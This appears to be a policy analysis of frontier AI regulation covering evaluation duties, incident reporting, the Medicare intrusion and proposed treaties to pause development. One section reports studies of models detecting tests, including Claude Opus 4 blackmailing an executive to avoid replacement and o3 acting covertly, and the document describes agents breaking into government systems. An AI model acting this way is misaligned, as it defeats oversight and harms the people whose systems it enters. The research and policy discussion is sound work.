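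California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publicly disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but do not require them to use any. According to CSIS, both bills required outside evaluation at some point but lost that requirement before becoming law. Illinois's S.B. 315 kept the requirement, in the form of an annual audit.

| Rule | Outside scrutiny | Security of weights | Whistleblower protection |
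|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 and code | Evaluation under the code, with two exceptions | Yes | Yes, mainly through a separate EU directive |
| California S.B. 53 | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used any | Yes | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Optional, with the same disclosure | Yes | No, removed from an earlier version |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | Compulsory annual audit | Yes | Yes |
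| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Annual audit for large developers, plus a licensed verifier for very large ones | Yes | No |

None of these rules imposes a general duty to be able to shut down an AI system. California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model fully, including modified copies, which is impossible once others have downloaded the weights. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would impose a similar duty for systems that an operator still runs. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill would direct the Department of Homeland Security to write rules within 90 days of enactment requiring covered companies to keep the ability to stop their systems.

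The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, has the most elaborate system of outside scrutiny. Each year, a large developer would have to pay a third party to check that the developer had followed its own framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the findings. A very large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate.

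The verifier would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. If it found a weakness, the company would have 14 days to say how it would respond, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that was enough. Within 30 days of the first report, the company would have to send the government its own account and the verifier's opinion. A verifier could lose its licence if the models it had approved turned out to be poorly protected, unless it had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice.

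Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed this model of regulation, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a law. But companies choose their own verifiers, so a strict verifier could lose customers to a lenient one. The risk of losing its licence discourages a verifier from being lenient, but perhaps only after a model has failed. The bill does require government auditors to report every year on whether the verifiers are independent of the industry.

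The bill also defines what "adequate" means. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. On a literal reading, a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster has an expected cost of

10⁻⁴ × $10¹² = $100 million a year,

so it would pass if it brought $200 million a year in benefits. That may be a tolerable bargain within one country. It is a bad standard for a treaty, because people abroad could bear much of the risk and receive few of the benefits. A treaty would need a limit on the risk to outsiders that did not rise with the developer's sales.

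### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked Congress for

OpenAI published a proposal for a federal law on 2 June 2026. The law would require developers to test for severe risks, publish their frameworks and hire an independent auditor every year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, would evaluate each frontier model before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the company could release the model anyway. The law would override state laws on the same risks.

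*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a clause-by-clause analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that most of what OpenAI's proposals depend on does not exist yet. OpenAI wants developers to measure loss of control and recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of AI), but there is no agreed way to measure either. CAISI would work out the methods with the companies it is supposed to test. "Severe risk", the term that triggers several of the duties, has no definition. The annual audit would check whether a company had followed its own framework, but not whether its public reports were complete or what it had blacked out.

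She worries most about a period in which neither set of rules would work, because Congress can displace state law in a day but the tests and auditors will take years to develop. The FRONTIER Act as introduced could create such a gap. Its ban on new state obligations has no starting date of its own, so it would presumably apply at once, while large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would keep stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast, but no bill text had followed by the end of the month.

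Anthropic published a rival proposal eight days after OpenAI's. It compares AI testing to aviation safety and would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. Khan says the two proposals differ sharply on what an evaluation is for. OpenAI's protects companies from an understaffed agency that might hold up a harmless product for months. Anthropic's gives the test results some consequences, but it also relies more on tests, and nobody has yet designed tests for some of the gravest risks. An earlier Anthropic proposal was the only one of the nine texts in the CSIS comparison without security measures for model weights.

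Both companies already give CAISI access to models before release under voluntary agreements, as do Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The disagreement is about whether the government could insist on access if a company stopped cooperating, and whether it could act on what it found.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is the fullest American example of self-regulation. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces its main terms, four "layers of controls and audits".

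Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and use, and to ensure that the models do not break into computer systems. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator must each check that these controls work. A committee of independent board members must receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

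The accord has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and the accord's text suggests only that it may one day make sense to turn the steps into law. The accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies will meet to work out standards among themselves. The four layers do not mention protecting weights from theft, publishing the auditor's findings or delaying a release when the auditor finds a problem.

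The accord still has some value. It includes Google and Meta, which were not among the first signatories of the Paris Call, and it makes a named group of directors responsible for safety. Those directors could not easily claim after an accident that nobody had told them. Companies can also change a voluntary scheme quickly when the technology changes. But a company could hire a sympathetic auditor, accept every excuse from its engineers, and still truthfully say that it had all four layers in place.

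Much of the accord could become compulsory without much controversy. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, finds bipartisan support for requiring frontier developers to adopt risk frameworks. Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, sees support for outside auditing among both large developers and safety advocates.

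### Should outside evaluation be compulsory?

The argument for compulsory evaluation starts from the developer's financial interest in a quick release. A company that has spent a billion dollars on a model loses money every week it delays the release. If it also chooses the tests and decides what counts as a pass, it can get a favourable result without lying. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who helped to write the EU's code, says companies should not "grade their own homework". Some evidence supports him. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found in 2025 that only three of seven leading firms reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

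Developers reply that outside testing creates its own dangers. Each additional person with access to an unreleased model increases the risk of a leak, and a report on how a model helped to design a weapon would interest people who want to build one. These risks justify controls on how evaluators work, but not excluding them. The FRONTIER Act would let developers require auditors to read documents on the company's premises and forbid them to copy anything. Secrecy is a more serious problem in a treaty, since the United States and China are very unlikely to let each other's officials examine their best models. Each country could instead license its own evaluators, provided that other parties could judge whether their work was honest.

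Compulsory evaluation also assumes that outsiders can find what the developer missed or preferred not to see, which depends heavily on their access. An evaluator who can only type questions into the finished product mostly measures its safeguards. To learn what the model could do for someone who had removed those safeguards, the evaluator needs a version without them, enough computing power, and several weeks. Seeing the developer's own test results also helps.

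Evaluators who rely on a company's goodwill for access have a reason not to annoy it. A legal right of access largely solves that problem. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and require them to state in their reports whatever they could not examine. The Act would not solve the shortage of skilled evaluators. Khan suggests that a government team could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, because there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover.

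An evaluation is also useful only if its result can change a decision, and most current schemes do not require any decision to depend on the result. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier can recommend corrections and tell the government about an imminent catastrophe, but only the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model, and only when the catastrophe is imminent. Even Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to be able to press companies to close gaps earlier.

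There is good evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in use, which makes it harder to give test results more weight. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would correctly pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group.

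Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed models in an invented company where they could prevent their own replacement by blackmailing an executive. In one version, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This does not prove that the belief caused the difference, because the model's conclusion and its behaviour could have had a common cause.

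Apollo Research, a British evaluation company, and OpenAI came closer to showing that awareness of being tested changes how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), they trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. When the researchers varied this awareness directly, more awareness led to fewer covert actions, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

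All these models date from 2025, and more capable ones have replaced them. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that oversight is becoming harder as models grow more powerful, partly because the reasons for their behavior are harder to understand.

These findings give much more reason to doubt good test results than bad ones. A model that helps a tester plan a biological attack has the ability to do so, whether or not it detected the test. If it refuses, it may lack the ability, or it may have detected the test. A treaty could therefore reasonably let a bad result delay a release, but not let a good one excuse the developer from its other duties. Developers still need to secure the model's weights and maintain a working off switch after a clean test, because the test may have missed a dangerous ability.

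Evaluators could also rely less on staged tests if they saw how a model behaved in ordinary work. This is the main reason to use embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company for months with continuous access to its models, staff and records. They could read the logs of agents doing real tasks for the company's engineers, and they would know about a model that the company used internally but never released. The FRONTIER Act comes close to embedded evaluation by requiring "ongoing assessment" that includes internal use.

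Evaluators who share an office with a company's engineers may start to see things as the engineers do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the same difficulty with the resident inspectors it stations at nuclear power plants, and it limits how long each may stay at one site. An AI treaty could copy that rule and have evaluators paid from a common fund rather than by the company they are watching.

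## Duties to report incidents and warn those affected

Even careful tests will miss some dangerous behaviour, so people outside the company may need to hear about an accident quickly. The main American and European rules require a developer to report serious incidents to its regulator, but not to warn the organisation its model has harmed. No treaty obliges one government to warn another about an AI system.

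### Who needs to know what

If an AI agent breaks into a port's computers, the public should have known beforehand that the model could do this. A duty to publish a model's capabilities and known risks helps customers, researchers and the port's security staff. But the published information describes the model in general, usually on the day of release, so it cannot warn anyone of a particular break-in.

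The regulator needs a confidential account of what went wrong, with logs and causes, so that it can order a correction and notice when several developers have the same problem. The port needs to know only which machines the agent entered, which passwords it used and whether it is still there, but it needs this within hours. Other governments need to know whether their own ports are exposed. The duty to warn them belongs to states, because a company is badly placed to judge which governments need the warning.

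None of these disclosures can replace another. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (S.B. 53, 2025) exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. Officials may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but victims and foreign governments are not on the list. A company that emails the port still has not informed the regulator. A state can pass on only what it knows, so a treaty on warnings between states would work only if companies had to report to their home governments.

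Data-breach laws do not fill the gap. They generally require the organisation that held the data to report the breach, because intruders are not expected to report themselves. When an AI agent breaks into a system, the developer of its model may be the first to know, and the victim may never find out.

### Deadlines in current rules

The EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported without undue delay but doesn't specify a number of days. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Act's code of practice, sets four deadlines that depend on the type of harm. California and New York each set one general deadline. New York's is in the RAISE Act, whose final text is the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

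| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline | The clock starts when the developer... |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | learns that its model was involved |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | learns that its model was involved |
| EU code | Death | 10 days | learns that its model was involved |
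| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | learns that its model was involved |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | discovers the incident |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | concludes that it happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe so |
| California and New York | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | discovers the risk |

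If a developer read on 3 March that a port had shut down, and found in its logs on 20 March that its own agent had caused the shutdown, the code would require a report by 22 March. The first report may be incomplete, but the developer must update it at least every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. A cybersecurity breach has a shorter deadline than a death, presumably because an intrusion can keep spreading while the developer writes its report.

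New York's reporting deadline is harder to delay than California's. The 72 hours start once a company has the facts, so it cannot gain time by postponing the meeting at which it would formally conclude that an incident had occurred. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, treats this deadline as one of the main differences from California's law. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, while California's has applied since the start of 2026.

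The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. Both states count the theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer has nothing to report under this heading until someone is hurt. The other headings are loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophe (with the same thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act); and a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls, if that happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

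### The Medicare intrusion

A 2026 incident in Australia shows how these rules would work in practice. An OpenAI agent collecting information on public medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

- **18 June.** The agent, running on an unreleased model, opened non-public Medicare statistics.
- **August.** OpenAI learned of the intrusion while reviewing past training incidents, a review that followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face.
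- **10 September.** OpenAI notified the government by writing to a publicly available email address. These first three dates come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.
- **Late September.** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public.
- **6 October.** Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney.
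- **10 November.** Albanese announced that companies would have to report such incidents, as CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* relates.

The government learned of the intrusion 84 days after it happened. OpenAI learned of it in August, but the news reports do not give the day, so the company held the information for between 10 and 40 days. The table tests that delay against each rule, as if the rule had required a report to the Australian government.

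| Rule | Would it cover the intrusion? | Due date, counted from discovery in August | Due date, counted from 18 June | Was 10 September too late after discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, 5 days | Arguably | 6 August to 5 September | 23 June | Yes |
| California, 15 days | Probably not | 16 August to 15 September | 3 July | Only if OpenAI knew before 26 August |
| New York, 72 hours | Probably not, and not yet in force | 4 August to 3 September | 21 June | Yes |

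The EU code is the only one of the three that might have applied. It covers only serious cyberattacks, and OpenAI said that the agent had reached no personal health records. It is also unclear whether the duty extends to a model not yet on the market. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the underlying rules as applying to models released from 2 August 2025, but the code refers to serious incidents throughout a model's life, including its development. In any case, the report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, which has no duty under the code to notify the Australian government.

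California's law would not have applied, because nobody was hurt. Only its heading on deception might have covered the incident, but a model that gets round a safeguard has not necessarily deceived anyone, and opening a file of medical statistics does little to show an increased risk of catastrophe. New York's definition is almost identical. The agent did not break any current Australian law either, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the news aggregator Head Topics' version of the November announcement. OpenAI showed poor judgement in delaying, but no regulator could have punished it for that.

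If the reporting period had started on 18 June, every deadline would have passed by 3 July, weeks before OpenAI knew there was anything to report. Such a rule would in effect require developers to detect every incident within days, which is too harsh when an incident is well hidden. But if the period started only at discovery, a company could avoid reporting by not reading its logs. A treaty should start the period when the developer knew or should have known about the incident, and should separately require developers to look for incidents.

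Kwon said OpenAI delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Waiting has some merit, because an early warning may turn out to be wrong and an agency that gets many false alarms will stop reading them. However, Services Australia, which runs the portal, could have closed the hole and saved its own records without knowing why the agent had come. Kwon concluded that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". He also said staff chose the recipient because they saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. When OpenAI found another intrusion shortly before the hearing, this time affecting the state of New South Wales, it alerted the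 government there within 48 hours, which would have met all three deadlines in the table.

### Incidents that nobody has noticed

Kwon agreed at the hearing that, without OpenAI's email, the Medicare intrusion might never have become known. OpenAI found it only because a much larger incident had prompted the company to search its records. It has since extended that search back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times, and Information Age reports that it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. The search covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses some 7,000 processors and costs over $500,000 a day.

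A small operator could not pay that much, but it would also have far fewer records to read. Monitoring agents as they run is cheaper than reconstructing their actions months later. The EU code recognises that much of the evidence may be gone by the time a company learns of an incident. According to KBC, OpenAI now monitors the models it is training in real time, with an alarm that goes off if one misuses the internet. A duty to look for incidents could require this kind of monitoring, along with logs kept long enough for an investigator to use.

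Deadlines also need somebody to enforce them. Services Australia, the victim in the Medicare case, has itself a poor record under Australia's data-breach law. It reported 165 breaches to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25, 117 of them at least 50 days after becoming aware of them, according to a federal audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI's delay after discovery was shorter than 50 days, even on the least favourable assumption about the date.

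Near misses are harder to write into a rule. The EU code defines a near miss as a serious incident that could have happened but did not. Developers must include patterns of near misses in a report on a serious incident if the two seem connected, but they do not have to report near misses alone. The American definitions mostly leave them out. Yet near misses can expose a fault before it causes serious harm, because the same fault that let an agent read some statistics could let another one read patients' files.

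A large operator's agents may try to get past access controls thousands of times a day, and a regulator could not read a separate report on each attempt. The regulator could instead ask for prompt individual notice whenever an agent gets out of its test environment or enters someone else's system, and for a quarterly count of all other attempts. The Medicare intrusion would have required individual notice under that rule, although it did little damage.

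### Reports that help attackers or prosecutors

An incident report may explain how to break into a computer that its owner has not yet fixed. Software engineers usually tell the owner first and publish the details after the fix, often with a limit of about 90 days on the wait. AI has made this wait more dangerous. Head Topics reports that Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said the time between the detection of a weakness and its first use by an attacker had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. By that figure, even a five-day deadline for warning the victim is too long.

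Restricting who reads a report is a better response to this risk than not reporting. California and New York keep the reports confidential and will publish only anonymised, combined figures each year, starting in 2027 and 2028 respectively. Sharing reports between governments is more delicate, because an intelligence service could exploit a weakness before its owner fixed it. A treaty could give the affected state the technical details immediately, and give other parties a general warning first and the details after the repair.

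Companies also fear that their reports will be used against them. The EU code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal compares this to European data-breach notices, which do not automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. The doubt is reasonable, because the code does not stop a regulator or a claimant from using the facts in the report. The right to silence also gives companies little protection. In the United States, the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination protects individuals, not corporations.

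Companies can have a strong incentive to stay silent. California's maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI was spending on two days of its search. A company that expected a large lawsuit might prefer to risk the fine. Aviation partly addresses this problem by protecting pilots who report. American pilots can send confidential safety reports to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover deliberate or criminal acts.

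Australia's government is considering a new criminal offence of failing to prevent a model's misconduct, but according to Head Topics, companies that report incidents on time can expect some protection from penalties. That protection will have to be specific, because companies facing possible prosecution have little reason to rely on a vague promise of leniency. One workable rule would bar prosecutors from using the report as evidence but let them obtain the company's original logs. Victims should keep their right to compensation whatever the regulator promises the company.

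OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome compulsory reporting. A company that reports voluntarily gets bad headlines while a competitor that stays quiet does not, and a common rule removes that disadvantage. The deadline for Australian companies to report incidents is not yet settled. The government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027.

### Protection for employees

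An employee may be the only person willing to report an incident that managers would rather keep quiet. California's law forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for disclosures or silencing them by contract. It protects employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents (CalMatters, 2025). They may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

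Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to employees who use it. If an employee shows in court that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This demanding standard matters because an employer can nearly always find another reason for a dismissal.

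But the law would have given little protection to an OpenAI engineer who learned of the Medicare intrusion in August and wanted to tell the Australian government. The intrusion was probably not a reportable incident, so OpenAI broke no duty under the Act by keeping quiet about it, and it posed no obvious risk of catastrophe. Even if it had posed such a risk, the Act does not protect disclosures to foreign governments. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but it protects reports of illegal conduct, and it is hard to say which law OpenAI broke by keeping quiet.

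The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers a wider group, including contractors and former employees. The code of practice also says that a company with a healthy attitude to risk does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities well-founded information about systemic risks, but it offers this only as an example of good practice. The experts who led drafting of the chapter thought the existing protection was inadequate and asked for a dedicated channel for reporting anonymously to the AI Office.

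A treaty could close the gap that the Medicare case exposes by requiring each party to protect employees who warn the government of an affected country. Developers would object that such warnings could reveal trade secrets to a foreign rival. The protection could therefore cover only the information the victim needs (the time, the system and the type of access) and exclude the model's design.

### One state warning another

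A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after radiation alarms went off at a Swedish power station more than 1,000 kilometres away. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when radioactive material may cross a border in quantities that matter for another state's safety, even if a private company runs the reactor. The state where the accident happened must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The treaty sets no deadline in hours, and reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is optional.

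The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, give a state 48 hours to assess an urgent local report and then 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization if the event may be an international emergency. Officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the state must notify the WHO, so it has to report well before it is certain that the event is an emergency.

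These criteria date from 2005 and were strongly influenced by SARS. China reported an outbreak of 305 cases on 11 February 2003, 87 days after the first known patient fell ill. The delay breached no duty to notify, because the regulations then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. California's list of critical safety incidents has the same weakness as those regulations, since its drafters had to guess which dangers would come first. A test modelled on the four health questions would have covered the Medicare intrusion, because it was unexpected, though not very serious, and OpenAI's agents had caused similar trouble in other countries.

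The 2005 International Health Regulations let the WHO act on unofficial information. On 31 December 2019, the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on a local health authority's website, and it asked China about them the next day. China had 24 hours to give an initial reply but did not provide information until 3 January. The regulations set no penalty for a late reply. The right to ask is still valuable, and an AI treaty could give an international body the same right when it learns of an incident from the press.

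Both systems require each state to have a contact point that other governments can reach at any hour. Australia lacked an equivalent for AI companies, and OpenAI's warning went to a general inbox. Head Topics reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, and that nobody had formally told the government by then.

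Warnings are also easier to compare if they come in the same form. The OECD has published a common reporting framework for AI incidents with 29 criteria, such as the type of harm and who suffered it. This framework is separate from the OECD's questionnaire under the Hiroshima Process. The OECD also runs a monitor that collects incidents from the news. In draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, the European Commission (2025) commits to aligning EU incident reporting with the OECD framework "wherever possible". A shared form would save a company from writing several different reports about one accident, but governments would still have to agree on which accidents companies must report and how soon.

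The United States and China have taken a first step towards warning each other. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Washington announced on 25 September 2026 a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The next exchange was due by November.

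A communication channel lets two governments warn each other but does not oblige them to. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, but did not promise until 1971 to notify each other immediately of an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. An equivalent promise on AI would have to cover an AI agent that escapes from one country and attacks computers in the other, because the country attacked could easily mistake the incident for a deliberate attack by the other state.

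## Duties to limit or stop development

A developer could test its models, guard the weights and report every incident, and still build larger models as fast as it could afford to. Some researchers want a treaty to prevent that. Their proposals range from banning a short list of uses to halting development, possibly for decades.

### Red lines, caps, pauses and prohibitions

A red line is a ban on a particular use or behaviour. A treaty might forbid anyone to let an AI system launch a nuclear weapon, or to run a system that copies itself onto other people's computers. The developer still trains the systems it had planned to train, but its engineers also check that they won't do the forbidden thing, and the operator watches for signs that they have. The EU's AI Act already contains red lines, such as its ban on systems that manipulate people in ways likely to cause significant harm.

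Red lines are harder to apply to accidents. If a treaty had banned AI systems from entering government computers without permission, OpenAI's agent would have crossed the line when it opened the Medicare statistics in June 2026, although nobody at the company had told it to. OpenAI would have been in breach that day if the ban were an obligation of result, but if it were an obligation of conduct, somebody would have had to judge how carefully OpenAI had trained and confined the agent.

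A compute cap limits the size of a training run, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer calculates the expected total before the run starts, keeps count during training and stops at the limit. The cap may have little effect on the work of staff who sell or maintain existing models.

Under a triggered pause, the developer may train until a test gives a bad result. It must then stop the run, secure the unfinished weights and wait for permission to continue. The developer would have to plan for a pause, which could leave thousands of expensive chips idle.

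A standing prohibition makes training above a certain level unlawful until the parties agree otherwise, regardless of test results. It may also cover research that would allow a smaller training run to produce an equally powerful system. Researchers looking for better training methods would then have to stop or ask for permission, while their colleagues could continue selling existing products.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

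Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the most detailed prohibition in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. The institute uses "superintelligence" to mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and expects it to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The draft agreement defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No court could apply that test in time, so the draft presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

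| Training computation | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Nothing |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report the run in advance, give inspectors access to the code and data, use only approved techniques and wait for written approval |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Not train, unless the run falls under a special exception, for example for medical technology |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Not train, with the same exceptions |

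The 400-billion-parameter model used as an example earlier took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 36 times the limit. The draft would let people keep using such models, partly because nobody could recall the published ones, but it would restrict how much more training they receive. For the example model, the limit of 10²³ FLOP allows

10²³ ÷ (6 × 4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁰ tokens,

or about 42 billion tokens of further text. Stripping out a published model's safeguards takes far less, so nobody would need approval for it. The draft is aimed at future models, and does little about the misuse of present ones.

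A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, who must both be physically present and can each refuse. This rule applies in every country that joins the treaty, so if France joined, Mistral would need a Chinese inspector's approval to train a fairly small model there. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits but gives the decision to an international agency. A council of 15 states, deciding mostly by majority, would oversee the agency. A run would be approved automatically after 30 days without a response or a request for more time. The United States and China would find the two-inspector version easier to accept, but most other states would probably prefer the council.

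A cap on computation alone would not keep models at their present level, so the draft by Scher and colleagues also restricts research into more efficient training, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips. A technical body would classify such research as either controlled, which may continue under supervision, or prohibited, which nobody may conduct, fund, teach or publish.

The draft allows work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, as long as it does not advance general abilities. But a team that finds a cheaper way to train a model of protein structures may also have found a cheaper way to train a chatbot. The team would have to report this accidental discovery to a national agency, which would try to keep it from spreading.

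States that stayed out of the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them, and could face sabotage or, as a last resort, military attack if they tried to build superintelligence. A party could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips, so withdrawing would not leave it free to train AI models.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not ready to sign, and sketch six stages as one possible path:

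1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and give notice of major training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work out how to build superintelligence safely.
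6. The world puts their solutions into practice.

The US–China channel for AI incidents announced in September 2026 would fit the second stage.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would stop development only after a bad finding. The paper reviews earlier proposals for international agreements, whose thresholds for regulation range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Its own treaty would let AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, set the threshold.

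The institutes would periodically examine any model above the threshold during its development, with some access to its inner workings. Private auditors could check the company's security and management. If the institutes decided that the model posed an unacceptable risk from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use, governments would have to ensure that the developer paused. Ideally, the treaty would cover military and state laboratories as well as companies. It would make no exception for an international research institute, although several rival proposals would let one build models forbidden to everyone else.

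The trigger for the pause is not entirely clear. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the pause begins when they determine that it does. If a model passed a safety test that it seemed to recognise as a test, the institutes might doubt that it was safe but have no proof that it was dangerous. Many results are likely to be similarly inconclusive, so the treaty would have to specify whether a developer must pause when the institutes are unsure.

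Researchers disagree about what evidence should decide whether development must pause. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Luca Righetti for tests realistic enough to persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to produce positive evidence of safety. They admit that developers cannot yet explain how their systems reach conclusions. A strict version of the requirement would therefore turn a conditional pause into something close to a standing prohibition.

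Deciding who judges the models is another difficulty. An institute may get deep access only to models from its own country, so the other parties would have to accept its findings. The American institute would then judge American companies, whose models the US military may want. The treaty also does not specify what would end a pause. Presumably the developer would have to change the model until the institutes were satisfied, but the pause could become permanent if the institutes had no deadline to respond.

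### When a limit should end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how a limit on development ends, which earlier proposals mostly neglected. How it ends depends on its purpose. A government that fears rogue AI may be ready to resume development while one that fears mass unemployment is not, so the parties have to agree on the dangers as well as the restriction. Finke also distinguishes relaxing a limit, for example by raising a cap in steps, from ending it.

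The paper grades seven arrangements on criteria including how accurately each reflects the risk, how easily parties could verify that its condition had been met, and how much sovereignty it leaves them.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing the limit | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed end date | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
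| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A single global development project | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress in safety research and society's readiness | High | Medium | Medium |
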